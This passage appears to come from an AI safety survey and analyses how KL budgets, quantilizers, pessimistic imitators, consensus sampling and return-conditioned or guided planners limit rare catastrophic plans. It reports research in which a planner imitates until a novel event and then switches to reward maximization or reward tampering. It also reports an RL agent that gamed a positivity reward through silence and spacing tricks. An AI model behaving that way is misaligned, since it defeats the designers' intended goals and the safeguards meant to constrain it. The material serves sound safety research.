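Both remedies look stronger together, as the warehouse cart example shows. Pessimism about a learned critic might lower the predicted value of the scanner trick, since no recording contains it. But if the reward is a written rule that counts scans, there is no learned estimate to correct, and the rule itself gives the trick a return of 400. The designers could instead count at most six parcels per trip. An unrestricted optimizer would then rank the trick equal to an honest six-parcel trip. A planner that uses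 exponential weighting with β = 1 would raise the trick's odds relative to an ordinary four-parcel trip only about sevenfold, leaving its probability under ten in a trillion.

Such a cap requires the designers to know roughly how good an honest plan can be. It also works poorly when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa gives the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few enormous gains and losses matter more than all the ordinary days. An agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for their size.

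## When the model only approximates the people it imitates

All the limits on rare disasters depend on a figure like the one-in-a-trillion chance of the scanner trick, but the recordings don't guarantee that figure. Although the demonstrators never used the trick, a model trained on a finite number of their trips usually assigns it some probability.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is enough to make a limit on KL divergence unreliable, because a system can stay close to a model of trusted people without staying close to the people themselves.

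### A small divergence in the wrong direction

KL(A ‖ B) averages over what A does, so it is large when A often does things that B rarely does. Swapping A and B can change the result completely. Three divergences matter here:

- Training makes KL(demonstrator ‖ model) small.
- Designers who use a KL penalty or budget keep KL(planner ‖ model) small.
- For safety, they want KL(planner ‖ demonstrator) to be small.

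Even if KL(demonstrator ‖ model) and KL(planner ‖ model) are both small, KL(planner ‖ demonstrator) can be large. Cohen and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, and the model gives heads a 1% chance. KL(demonstrator ‖ model) is then only about 0.01 nats, so training has gone well. If the planner copies the model exactly, KL(planner ‖ model) is zero. But KL(planner ‖ demonstrator) is infinite, because the planner's coin sometimes lands heads and the demonstrator's never does.

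Training heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something the demonstrators did, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never did. Suppose none of a million recorded cart trips contains the scanner trick. One model gives the trick a chance of one in a million per trip, and another, otherwise identical, gives it one in a trillion. The recordings are only 2.7 times as likely under the second model as under the first. Yet a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of plans could use the trick once in 10,000 trips with the first model, and at most once in 10 billion with the second.

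### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

To see whether a better learning method would fix this, Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized imitator that learns from its data as carefully as possible. It starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose their actions, uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each one from the recordings, and predicts actions by taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

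The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs for making predictions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), which formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

The main theorem concerns what happens after an event that has never occurred before. Suppose the cart has a clock, and all the recordings come from before 2030:

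1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Add an instruction to behave the same way until the clock shows 2030, and after that to search for the actions that earn the most reward.
2. The addition must describe the event, the reward, and a number that tells the search when its result is good enough. It also needs code for the search itself. Call the total length of the addition L bits.
3. The modified program therefore starts with about 2^(−L) times the weight of the original.
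4. Both programs predict exactly the same actions before 2030, so no recording from before 2030 can change their relative weights.
5. This is true of every program the imitator considers. When 2030 arrives, at least about 2^(−L) of its total weight is on programs that now maximize reward.
6. If the planner starts maximizing reward at that point, its actions are at most about 2^L times likelier than they were under the imitator. The divergence is at most L × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

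If the addition takes 100 bits, the planner can switch using about 69 nats of its budget. That total covers everything it does afterward, however long it runs and however well the demonstrators behaved. The planner can imitate faithfully until the event and then switch, without using any of its budget beforehand.

The theorem shows only that the planner can earn nearly the maximum reward within a modest budget. Whether this is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could take control of its own reward and set it permanently to the maximum. In that case, only unsafe strategies like this one earn nearly the maximum. The scanner trick is the equivalent for the cart.

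They do not conclude that designers should choose a different measure of closeness. They also examined total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. With a perfect copy, a cart with a limit of 0.1 could use the trick on 10% of its trips, while under any finite KL budget it could never use it.

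### Why more recordings help so slowly

More data normally makes an imitator more accurate, but the amount of data does not appear in the theorem's bound, so a larger dataset does not by itself justify a larger KL budget. Data affects the bound only indirectly, because a larger dataset leaves fewer simple events that have never happened in it. Once the recordings include 2030, for example, the planner has to wait for some other new event, which may take more bits to describe.

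Cohen and colleagues proved that this increase is very slow. Their proof uses the fact that the arrival of time step T is always unprecedented, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Most 12-digit numbers take about 40 bits, but some far larger numbers have very short descriptions, such as a one followed by a hundred zeros. The length of the simplest description of an unprecedented event still to come therefore grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

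The proof sets no limit on how long the agent can wait, and the next very simple number may come long after any real machine has stopped working. In practice, the argument depends on how often simple, novel events occur. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

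Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. They used the version trained only to predict text, not the one trained further to be a helpful assistant. Mixtral wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student, and a reinforcement learning agent took over the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

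The agent's base policy was Mixtral itself. The researchers first subtracted a fixed penalty for each nat of KL divergence from the base policy, but they could not find a good setting. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

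The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence uses so few tokens that many such replies fit into one episode. The 20-nat agents could reliably produce this mutual silence. They also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which left room for still more replies. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for the change in spacing, and they only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

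The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Which it more often judged better | Which it more often judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

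The agents used much of their budget on the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines, so staying silent used very little of the budget. This matches the theorem, in which the planner uses budget once to switch and then almost none to continue.

It also means that the average divergence per token is a poor measure of how much the behavior has changed. The researchers retrained the agents on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. A 20-nat agent in a long episode has the same average divergence per token as a 10-nat agent in a short one, about 0.04 nats, but it can use twice as much in total for the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

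A reply to the forum question *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* makes a similar point about language models in general. The writer suspected that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could still write well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should exploit its reward.

### How much the experiment confirms

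The experiment supports most of the steps in the argument. Mixtral gave a simple, unhelpful behavior enough probability for a small budget to reach it, and training found and amplified it. Cohen and colleagues note that they did not test whether reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event.

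The claim that the model departs from real people here is also partly a guess. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model shows it in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who says, for example, that they didn't want to be a bother. Their doubt is plausible, but they did not check Mixtral's training data. Staying silent uses little of this budget, but that is weaker evidence of a flaw, because a person who read a transcript with five blank lines from the teacher would also expect a sixth.

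In the published version of the paper, from July 2025, Cohen and colleagues still described the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The harm in the experiment was also small, since a silent teacher is unhelpful and perhaps condescending, but not catastrophic.

### Whether trained networks share the flaw

The point about the direction of the divergence applies to any imitator trained in the usual way, because it depends only on what training measures. The theorem requires much more of the imitator, which must consider every program and give some probability to each one that fits the data. A neural network might give a sudden switch to maximizing reward far less probability than such an imitator would, or it might give it more. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is just a formal description of very careful and open-minded reasoning. They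 argue that if such reasoning goes wrong, developers should be wary as real systems get closer to it.

The size of the budget also matters. The researchers describe the search code as small but don't give its size. If the whole addition took 1,000 bits, only 125 bytes, the theorem would guarantee a switch with a budget of 693 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 nats in the experiment. A budget of 20 nats might then be safe against this particular strategy. A limit of 0.001 nats per action looks very strict, but it would allow 1,000 nats over a million actions.

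The theorem proves that a highly rewarding policy exists within the KL budget. A perfect optimizer with that budget would find one at least as rewarding, but a weaker planner might not. How the planner steers the imitator also makes a large difference. With an addition of 100 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the imitator makes the switch with a probability of at least about one in 10^30. A KL budget of 69 nats is enough to make the switch certain, while taking the best of 1,000 samples could raise a probability of one in 10^30 only to one in 10^27. The imitator may be more likely to make the switch than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem itself is much more worrying for planners with a KL budget than for planners that draw a modest number of samples.

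Conditioning falls somewhere between the two, depending on the return designers ask for. If demonstrators often reached that return, ordinary programs explain it well, and the probability of the reward-maximizing ones stays negligible. If only reward-maximizing programs would ever reach it, they become the most likely explanation, much as the deceptive machine became the most likely author of a solution that people could hardly ever find.

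Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, have argued that unsteered imitation is safe. They discuss the worry that an imitator might learn "do this optimally" instead of "do this as a human would" because the first idea is simpler. They reply that a hypothesis has to explain the whole dataset, and that it is cumbersome to suppose people act like people nearly everywhere but optimally in a few special situations. They add that no human has ever shown the extreme optimal behavior in question.

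The theorem uses this kind of cumbersome hypothesis, a program that imitates people until 2030 and then behaves differently. The hypothesis has so little weight that someone sampling from the imitator would almost certainly never see the different behavior, but a planner with a large enough KL budget can look for it and make it certain.

A commenter on a forum summary of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared this with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker can change the picture only slightly, just as the planner can move only a few nats from the base model. Defenses against these attacks sometimes combine views of a picture at several scales, so the commenter suggested penalizing unusual summaries of a text as well as unusual tokens. An all-silent conversation should look odd in summary even if each blank line is easy to predict from the one before. The commenter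 wasn't sure a strange summary would also be improbable, and said someone would have to test it.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it, rather than averaging over its hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

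For example, suppose three plausible hypotheses assign probabilities of 50%, 45% and 40% to a cart passing a pillar on the left, and the rest to it passing on the right. The imitator goes left 40% of the time, goes right 50% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. If two of the hypotheses assign the scanner trick a probability of one in a million and the third assigns it zero, the imitator never uses it.

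A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses at least as likely as it is. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses in the plausible set, so the imitator is safer but asks for help more often. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses, and α is less than δ times its starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never leaves the set. For example, if the true description started with a weight of one in a million, an α below one in 100 million would keep it in the set with at least 99% probability.

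As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It follows that

KL(planner ‖ demonstrator) ≤ KL(planner ‖ pessimistic imitator)

so any limit on the right-hand side also limits the divergence that matters for safety. The planner can never do something that the demonstrator would never do. For things the demonstrator would do very rarely, the guarantee is only as good as a KL limit with a fully trusted base, which can still allow a large increase in the chance of a rare disaster.

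The first drawback is that the imitator sometimes has to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number over all time steps, so it asks less and less often. They tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the employee. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

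The proven bound is much weaker than this. With equal starting weights for all the hypotheses in the toy problem, it limits the sum of the cubes to about 2 × 10^50, while the sum in that run could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The bound grows roughly with the fourth power of how implausible the true hypothesis was at the start, which the researchers describe as a weakness.

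Readers of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that announced the work, debated how many questions a realistic imitator would need. One reader constructed a case in which some wrong hypothesis still differs from the true one at every decision, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in inverse proportion to the starting weight of the true hypothesis. For a description of a whole person, that weight would be extremely small.

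Cohen replied that this situation seemed preposterous in the real world. Most wrong hypotheses would make mistakes early, and each observation would eliminate a large share of them. After that, the number of questions would depend mainly on the ratio of the remaining weight on hypotheses that imitate well and then deliberately deviate to the weight on the truth.

Another reader sketched a scheme that needs fewer questions when choosing between two actions. The imitator takes the action with more weight behind it if the difference in weight is greater than the most that all the dangerous hypotheses could have together. Otherwise, it asks. The first reader agreed that this solves the problem for people who always act the same way in the same situation. But the number of questions still grows with the ratio of dangerous weight to true weight, and the first reader thought there was a significant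 chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more.

The other drawbacks are just as serious. The hypotheses must include the true description of the demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. The imitator is also as impractical to compute as the one it replaces. The planner may have no action that stays within its budget, in which case it has to stop and wait for a person.

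It would probably wait most often when it tries something new, because plausible models of the demonstrators are likely to disagree about the stitched-together routes that make Diffuser useful. One commenter on the 2025 paper objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't do. Another answered that rewards often extend further than behavior, since people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if the steps that led there look strange. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation and expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

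### Approximations with several models

A practical version might train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a sign of doubt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review an experiment by Menda and colleagues (2019), who found that an imitator was more robust when it handed control back to the demonstrator if the networks disagreed enough. Cohen and colleagues think ensembles may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend them where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important hypotheses.

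The same idea can check plans instead of producing them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a method that keeps a set of plausible theories about the world, and proves that the true theory very probably stays in the set. As long as it does, the real chance of harm is no higher than the highest chance predicted by any theory in the set. A designer could use this limit to reject plans from any planner, but would still need a true theory to include in the set.

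Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method that already runs on real models. The designers supply several models and say how many they think are safe, without saying which. The program then works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it.
2. It computes the probability that each model gives to this output.
3. If s of the models are supposed to be safe, it averages the s lowest probabilities and divides by the average over all the models. It accepts the output with that probability.
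4. If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times in total, and then declines to answer.

An output rarely passes the test if only one model gives it a high probability. With s = 1, the test uses the lowest probability any model gives, as the pessimistic imitator does. The chance of an unsafe output is provably at most R times the average chance among the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. This bound limits density ratios, so it avoids the weakness of a KL budget.

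Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return an encoded picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It declined 37% of the prompts when it had one try and none when it had four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same image model and so agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may agree very little on long answers, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce refusals. When every try fails, its algorithm has a 50% chance of returning one of the outputs it has just rejected.

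For an agent that plans from recorded behavior, the harder problem is that all the models may be wrong in the same way. Suppose three behavior models learned from the same million cart trips, and each gives the scanner trick the same probability, about one in a million. Consensus sampling would then accept the trick as readily as an ordinary delivery whenever a model generated it. The pessimistic imitator avoids this only because its hypotheses include one in which the demonstrators never use the trick. Networks trained the same way on the same recordings may all give the trick some probability.

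## Evidence from planners told what return to reach

Designers can set a decision transformer's target return as high as they like, so they can easily test what a behavior model does when the target exceeds any return in its training data. If sampling from the model limits extreme optimization, the agent should do about as well as the best demonstrators and no better.

For targets that the demonstrators did reach, the ideal answer is the same calculation as filtering whole plans for success. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to single actions:

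P(action | state, return R) = P(action | state) × P(R | state, action) / P(R | state)

Conditioning on a target return R makes an action more likely in a given state if it led to R more often than the alternatives did. An action that no demonstrator took in that state keeps a probability of zero. But if no recording reached R from that state, the formula divides zero by zero. The recordings then don't determine which action the agent should take, and its behavior depends on how its network happens to generalize.

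### Raising the target

In their 2021 experiments, Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and measured the return the agent earned. Target and earned returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on the video game Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent earned more than the highest return in the recordings when its target was set above that level.

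The Seaquest result shows that the best recording doesn't strictly limit the score a planner can reach. But the recordings there were poor, and beating the best of them doesn't take a strange or extreme strategy. In the main comparison, a network that only copied the recordings scored 2.1 on Seaquest and the decision transformer scored 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

Conditioning can change behavior a great deal within the recorded range. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room, and open a door in a third. The recorded random walks succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of them, a decision transformer with success as its target succeeded 94.6% of the time. With a 3.1% base rate, conditioning can make a successful walk at most 32 times more likely, and the agent came close to that limit. A network that copied only the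 successful walks did just as well, at 95.1%. Chen and colleagues also found that copying only the top tenth of the recordings gave an average score within two points of the decision transformer's across eight robot-control datasets. In these tests, asking for a high return was much like imitating the better recordings.

Most offline methods need an explicit penalty to keep the agent near its data, but the decision transformer did well without one. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the other methods need the penalty because they optimize a learned critic and so exploit its errors, while a decision transformer has no critic.

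### Targets far outside the data

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested much higher targets in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. On the weakest of three Walker datasets, RvS's performance rose with the target up to about the best recorded return, then dropped sharply. The decision transformer's performance stayed roughly level however high the target was.

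They suspected that the difference came from how a transformer processes its input. The target and the state are separate items in the input sequence, and a transformer can give any item very little weight. RvS takes both as a single input, so it cannot leave out the target in this way. To test this, they built a decision transformer that merges the two items into one. Its performance followed the target within the range of returns in the data and fell quickly beyond that range, as RvS's had.

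The level performance is real, but it comes from a network that ignores unusual target returns, and a small design change removes it. It is also not clear that ignoring the target is better. When Nguyen and colleagues set the target to an expert's return on nine D4RL datasets, RvS failed badly on two HalfCheetah datasets but averaged 80 on the six Hopper and Walker datasets, where the decision transformer averaged 73.

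Their remedy has two parts. First, training uses high-return recordings more often. Second, the program takes recordings from the top 5%, raises their return labels at random to at least the highest return in the dataset, and trains the network to output the recorded actions anyway. This teaches the network that when someone asks for an unheard-of return, it should do what the best demonstrators did. The decision transformer received only the first part. The table gives scores with the expert's return as the target:

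| Network | Average of nine datasets | HalfCheetah, partly trained agent | HalfCheetah, that agent's training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 64.6 | 16.2 | −0.4 |
| RvS with the remedy | 76.5 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| Decision transformer | 66.7 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Decision transformer with the remedy | 71.9 | 41.6 | 36.9 |

Capping the target at the best recorded return would be a simpler remedy, but the best target for RvS varied between datasets, and on one Walker dataset it was only 80% of the best recorded return. Finding the best target takes trial runs in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

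When given an impossible target return, none of these agents produced an extreme plan that scored well. They either behaved as before or performed badly. This somewhat supports the optimistic view, though D4RL has no mistaken reward for an agent to exploit. Poor performance can also be dangerous even when optimization doesn't cause it, as when a robot falls over because its network received an unfamiliar number.

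### When the agent disregards the target

Asking for a return that the designers would be happy with, as Marks suggested, works only if the agent responds to the number. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that agents often do not, even for targets well within the data. They tested seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns. When trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the decision transformer earned about the same return whichever target they set, and far overshot the low ones. The network gave most of its weight to the states and very little to the target.

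The paper's own design processes the targets separately and feeds them into every layer of the network, so that its output has to depend on them. On a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, the average gap between target and result over twelve robot datasets fell from 19.5 points to 10.8. On the Atari game Qbert, it fell from 184 to 41. An average gap of 184 is possible only if many returns landed outside the requested range, so a moderate target did not guarantee a moderate result.

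The new design also did better when the goal was simply a high return, scoring 93.7 on recordings of a partly trained Hopper, compared with 67.6 for the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, got a similar gain with a different change. They argue that only the latest target matters, because the earlier ones repeat which rewards the agent has already received. Their network takes only states and actions as input, and the latest target adjusts its output just before it produces an action. This raised the score on the same Hopper data from 68.3 to 99.4. Hiding the old targets from an ordinary decision transformer gave only 69.1, so most of the gain came from giving the current target more influence. Two designs from 2025 in the same comparison scored 98.3 and 87.2.

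These results weaken the case for relying on the flat performance that Nguyen and colleagues saw. Designers treat a weak response to the target as a defect, and fixing it raises scores. Tanaka and colleagues tested their fix only on targets within the recorded range, and Wang and colleagues reported scores without testing a range of targets. If the merged-input experiment is a guide, newer designs may respond more strongly to an impossible target than the original did. They may also be safer with modest targets, because an agent that follows its target closely can be told to stop at an ordinary return.

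### Why the models rarely beat their best recording

A decision transformer can also fail to exceed its data because it has trouble combining the good parts of different recordings. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a small example. A task has two steps. At each step the agent can press a red button, which pays nothing, or a blue one, which pays 1. There are two recordings:

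- red, then blue, for a return of 1
- blue, then red, for a return of 1

Pressing blue twice would earn 2. The recordings contain every action at every step, and nothing in the task is random. But both recordings are labeled "return 1" at the first step, and red is pressed in one and blue in the other, so the model learns to press each half the time.

Now the designers ask for a return of 2. Zhou and colleagues assume that a decision transformer given an unseen target acts on a mixture of what it learned from recordings in the same state. It then sometimes presses red first, which makes a return of 2 impossible. The conclusion depends on this assumption, and a network that had learned from other tasks that pressing blue is rewarded might do better.

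A second proof doesn't need the assumption, but it applies only to models whose only inputs are the current state and the return still wanted. It uses two tasks with different rewards whose recordings are indistinguishable to such a model. The best first action differs between the tasks, so any such model loses at least half a point on average in one of them.

This fits a condition from an earlier paper, *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022). As *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains, the recordings must include whole trajectories that begin at the starting state and earn the high return, not just good fragments. The number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if only one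 sequence of 20 two-way choices earns the top return, demonstrators choosing at random will produce it about once in a million attempts.

Chen and colleagues' model did join pieces of random walks into short paths, but the program reset the target return at each point instead of keeping the one set at the start. The new target was the highest return that the model predicted was possible from there. In the two-button task, resetting the target would correct the second step but not the first, where both buttons carry the same label.

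Zhou and colleagues also tested the problem in a maze. Half the recordings reached the goal by a detour, and the other half started along the direct route but stopped partway. A decision transformer earned 57.2, which was more than the average recording (40.7) but less than the best (71.8). In three robot-arm tasks, some recordings showed only the first half of the job, such as opening a drawer, and others only the second half, such as taking out the object inside. The decision transformer never completed any of the three.

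For anyone worried about extreme plans, this is reassuring. An agent that can't combine opening a drawer with reaching into it is unlikely to assemble a long, unprecedented scheme from ordinary steps. But it is also a serious limit on what the agent can do, so researchers have worked to remove it. Zhou and colleagues' solution has four steps:

1. Train a dynamics model and a behavior model on the recordings.
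2. Let the behavior model act inside the dynamics model, which produces many simulated trajectories.
3. Keep only the trajectories whose predicted return is higher than that of the best recording.
4. Train a new return-conditioned model on those.

The new model earned 91.5 in the maze and completed the robot-arm tasks 48%, 51% and 68% of the time. It achieves these results through the kind of selection that critics of sampled planning warn about. Step 3 keeps a trajectory because a learned model predicts that it will do better than anything recorded, and some of those predictions will be wrong. With a weaker dynamics model, success at moving an object to a tray fell from 48% to zero. A flawed reward creates a different danger, because step 3 would keep the warehouse cart's scanner trick if the behavior model ever produced it. The new model would then learn the trick as if it were ordinary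 recorded behavior.

In some tasks, trajectories can't be joined because they never meet. A reply in a conversation is written one word at a time, so two replies that begin differently never become the same text. Sodhi and colleagues therefore expected decision transformers to perform only slightly worse in dialogue than methods that can join trajectories.

### Conditioning on luck

Return conditioning can also produce reckless behavior when the data contains every action and demonstrators have reached the target return. Suppose an agent can either take a certain 5 or accept a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. If the designers ask for 10, the agent will gamble, because only the gamble can pay 10.

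Every recording with a return of 10 is a gamble that paid off. By the formula at the start of this section, the agent gambles with probability 1, even if the demonstrators hardly ever did. It earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 5 every time. More recordings don't help, because the model has already learned correctly what people did when they got 10, which is different from what someone should do to get a high return.

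Asking for a lower return does less harm. If the demonstrators chose each action half the time and the designers ask for a return of at least 5, the agent gambles on only 9% of its turns and its return averages about 4.6.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that a modest target can also fail. In their example, one action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of large losses the other half. A third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. The demonstrators choose among the three at random. Of the recordings that earned 1, two-thirds took the first action and one-third took the second. An agent with a target of 1 copies those proportions and averages −0.17.

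They also proved when this problem disappears. With unlimited data and a perfect network, an agent reliably reaches a goal only if, for every action along the way,

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal reached)

In other words, knowing that the demonstrators reached the goal must reveal nothing further about how the world responded to them. The first gamble violates this badly, because it pays off one time in ten in reality but every time among the recordings that earned 10. Conditioning on the goal selects for lucky outcomes as well as good choices, and the agent controls only its choices.

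This leaves a gap in the mathematical protection. As with a quantilizer, conditioning on a return that a fraction q of recordings reached makes no trajectory more than 1/q times likelier. But that limit applies to the conditioned distribution, which assumes good luck. When the agent acts, some trajectories can be far more than 1/q times likelier, as a variation on the warehouse cart shows.

Suppose the cart gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time, 0 for arriving late and −10 for crashing. The elevator is free on one trip in ten, and the cart then arrives on time. Otherwise, the cart can only be on time by driving down a staircase. When the elevator was busy, the demonstrators tried this on one trip in a thousand. The cart arrived on time in half of those attempts and crashed in the other half.

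- The demonstrators were on time on about 10% of trips and crashed on 0.045%.
- The designers ask for a return of 1. About a tenth of the recordings qualify, so the limit suggests that crashes can become at most ten times likelier, or 0.45% of trips.
- In the conditioned distribution there are no crashes at all, because a cart that crashed never earned 1. A busy elevator is also very rare there.
- The real cart still finds the elevator busy on nine trips out of ten. The only recordings that earned 1 from that point used the stairs, so it uses them every time and crashes on 45% of all trips.

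That is 100 times the supposed limit, even though the reward accounted for the crashes and the demonstrators had taken the same route. The gap disappears when the environment has no randomness, because repeating the actions repeats the result. The standard robot and Atari benchmarks have almost no randomness, and Paster and colleagues point out that this has hidden the problem.

### Asking for an average instead

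Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each recording with an average that luck cannot affect. It sorts the recordings into groups, and it trains the grouping so that knowing a recording's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not what the world does next. Ideally, all the gambles end up in the same group, whether they won or lost. ESPER then labels each recording with its group's average return and trains a decision transformer on the new labels.

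In the first example, the gambles would have the label 1 and the safe choices the label 5, so an agent with a target of 5 would play safe. No recording would have the label 10 any more, so a target of 10 would become an ordinary out-of-range target.

In the three-action test, ESPER earned the maximum return of 1, while a standard decision transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target. In a version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games and the decision transformer won 57%. Using 20 times as much data did not improve the decision transformer's results. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good dynamics model, and the training that forms the groups can be unstable.

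The 2048 result may be due more to one implementation than to return conditioning. Wang and colleagues trained a plain decision transformer on the same kind of 2048 data, and it scored 0.93, better than ESPER. Their version always plays the action to which the network assigns the highest probability. This may partly explain the higher score, since the same rule would solve the three-action example, where the safe action is twice as likely as the gamble. The rule would not help the cart at the busy elevator, because only the stairs ever led to the target there.

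ESPER could help the cart. With ideal groups, always using the stairs when the elevator is busy would be labeled −3.95 and waiting would be labeled 0.1, so a cart with a target of 0.1 would wait. But that result depends on the reward of −10 for a crash. If the designers had left crashes out of the reward, using the stairs would be labeled 0.55, and a cart with the highest available target would take them.

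## Evidence from diffusion planners steered by gradients

A decision transformer receives a target return, which designers can set at an ordinary level. Gradient guidance has no target and pushes every unfinished plan toward a higher predicted return, however high the prediction already is, limited only by the guidance strength. If steering does turn sampled planners into optimizers, guided diffusion planners are a likely place to see it.

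### How the gradient enters the plan

Janner and colleagues guide Diffuser with a learned critic. Each round of denoising goes like this:

1. The diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner version of the plan, called the mean.
2. The program computes the gradient of the predicted return. For every number in the plan, this gives how fast the prediction would rise if that number increased.
3. The program shifts the mean along the gradient.
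4. It draws the next version of the plan at random around the shifted mean.

The shift in step 3 is

shifted mean = mean + scale × covariance × gradient of predicted return

The covariance describes how much random variation the model adds in that round, and the designers choose the scale. Suppose the plan's value for the cart's speed has a mean of 1 meter per second and a variance of 0.04, and the predicted return rises by 2 points for each extra meter per second. With a scale of 1, the program moves the mean to 1.08. Near the end of denoising, when the variance might be 0.0001, the same gradient moves it by only 0.0002. Guidance therefore affects the broad course of a plan more than its final details.

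The formula also determines how much KL divergence steering adds. Shifting a normal distribution adds, in nats, half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so the early shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the example adds 0.08 nats. The sum over all the numbers and rounds is an upper limit on the divergence of the finished plans. If the shifts in each of 20 rounds have a combined length of half a standard deviation, the limit is 2.5 nats. Doubling the scale, with the same gradients, raises it to 10 nats. For a disaster that the behavior model produces once in a million plans, a limit of 2.5 nats alone would allow a probability of up to 22%, and 10 nats would allow up to 76%. These are worst cases, but nothing in the procedure keeps the total below a chosen value.

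### Sharpening a conditioned model

Classifier-free guidance needs no gradient from a critic. During training, the program labels each example as successful or not, and hides the label some of the time, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. During sampling, the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

direction = unconditioned + w × (conditioned − unconditioned)

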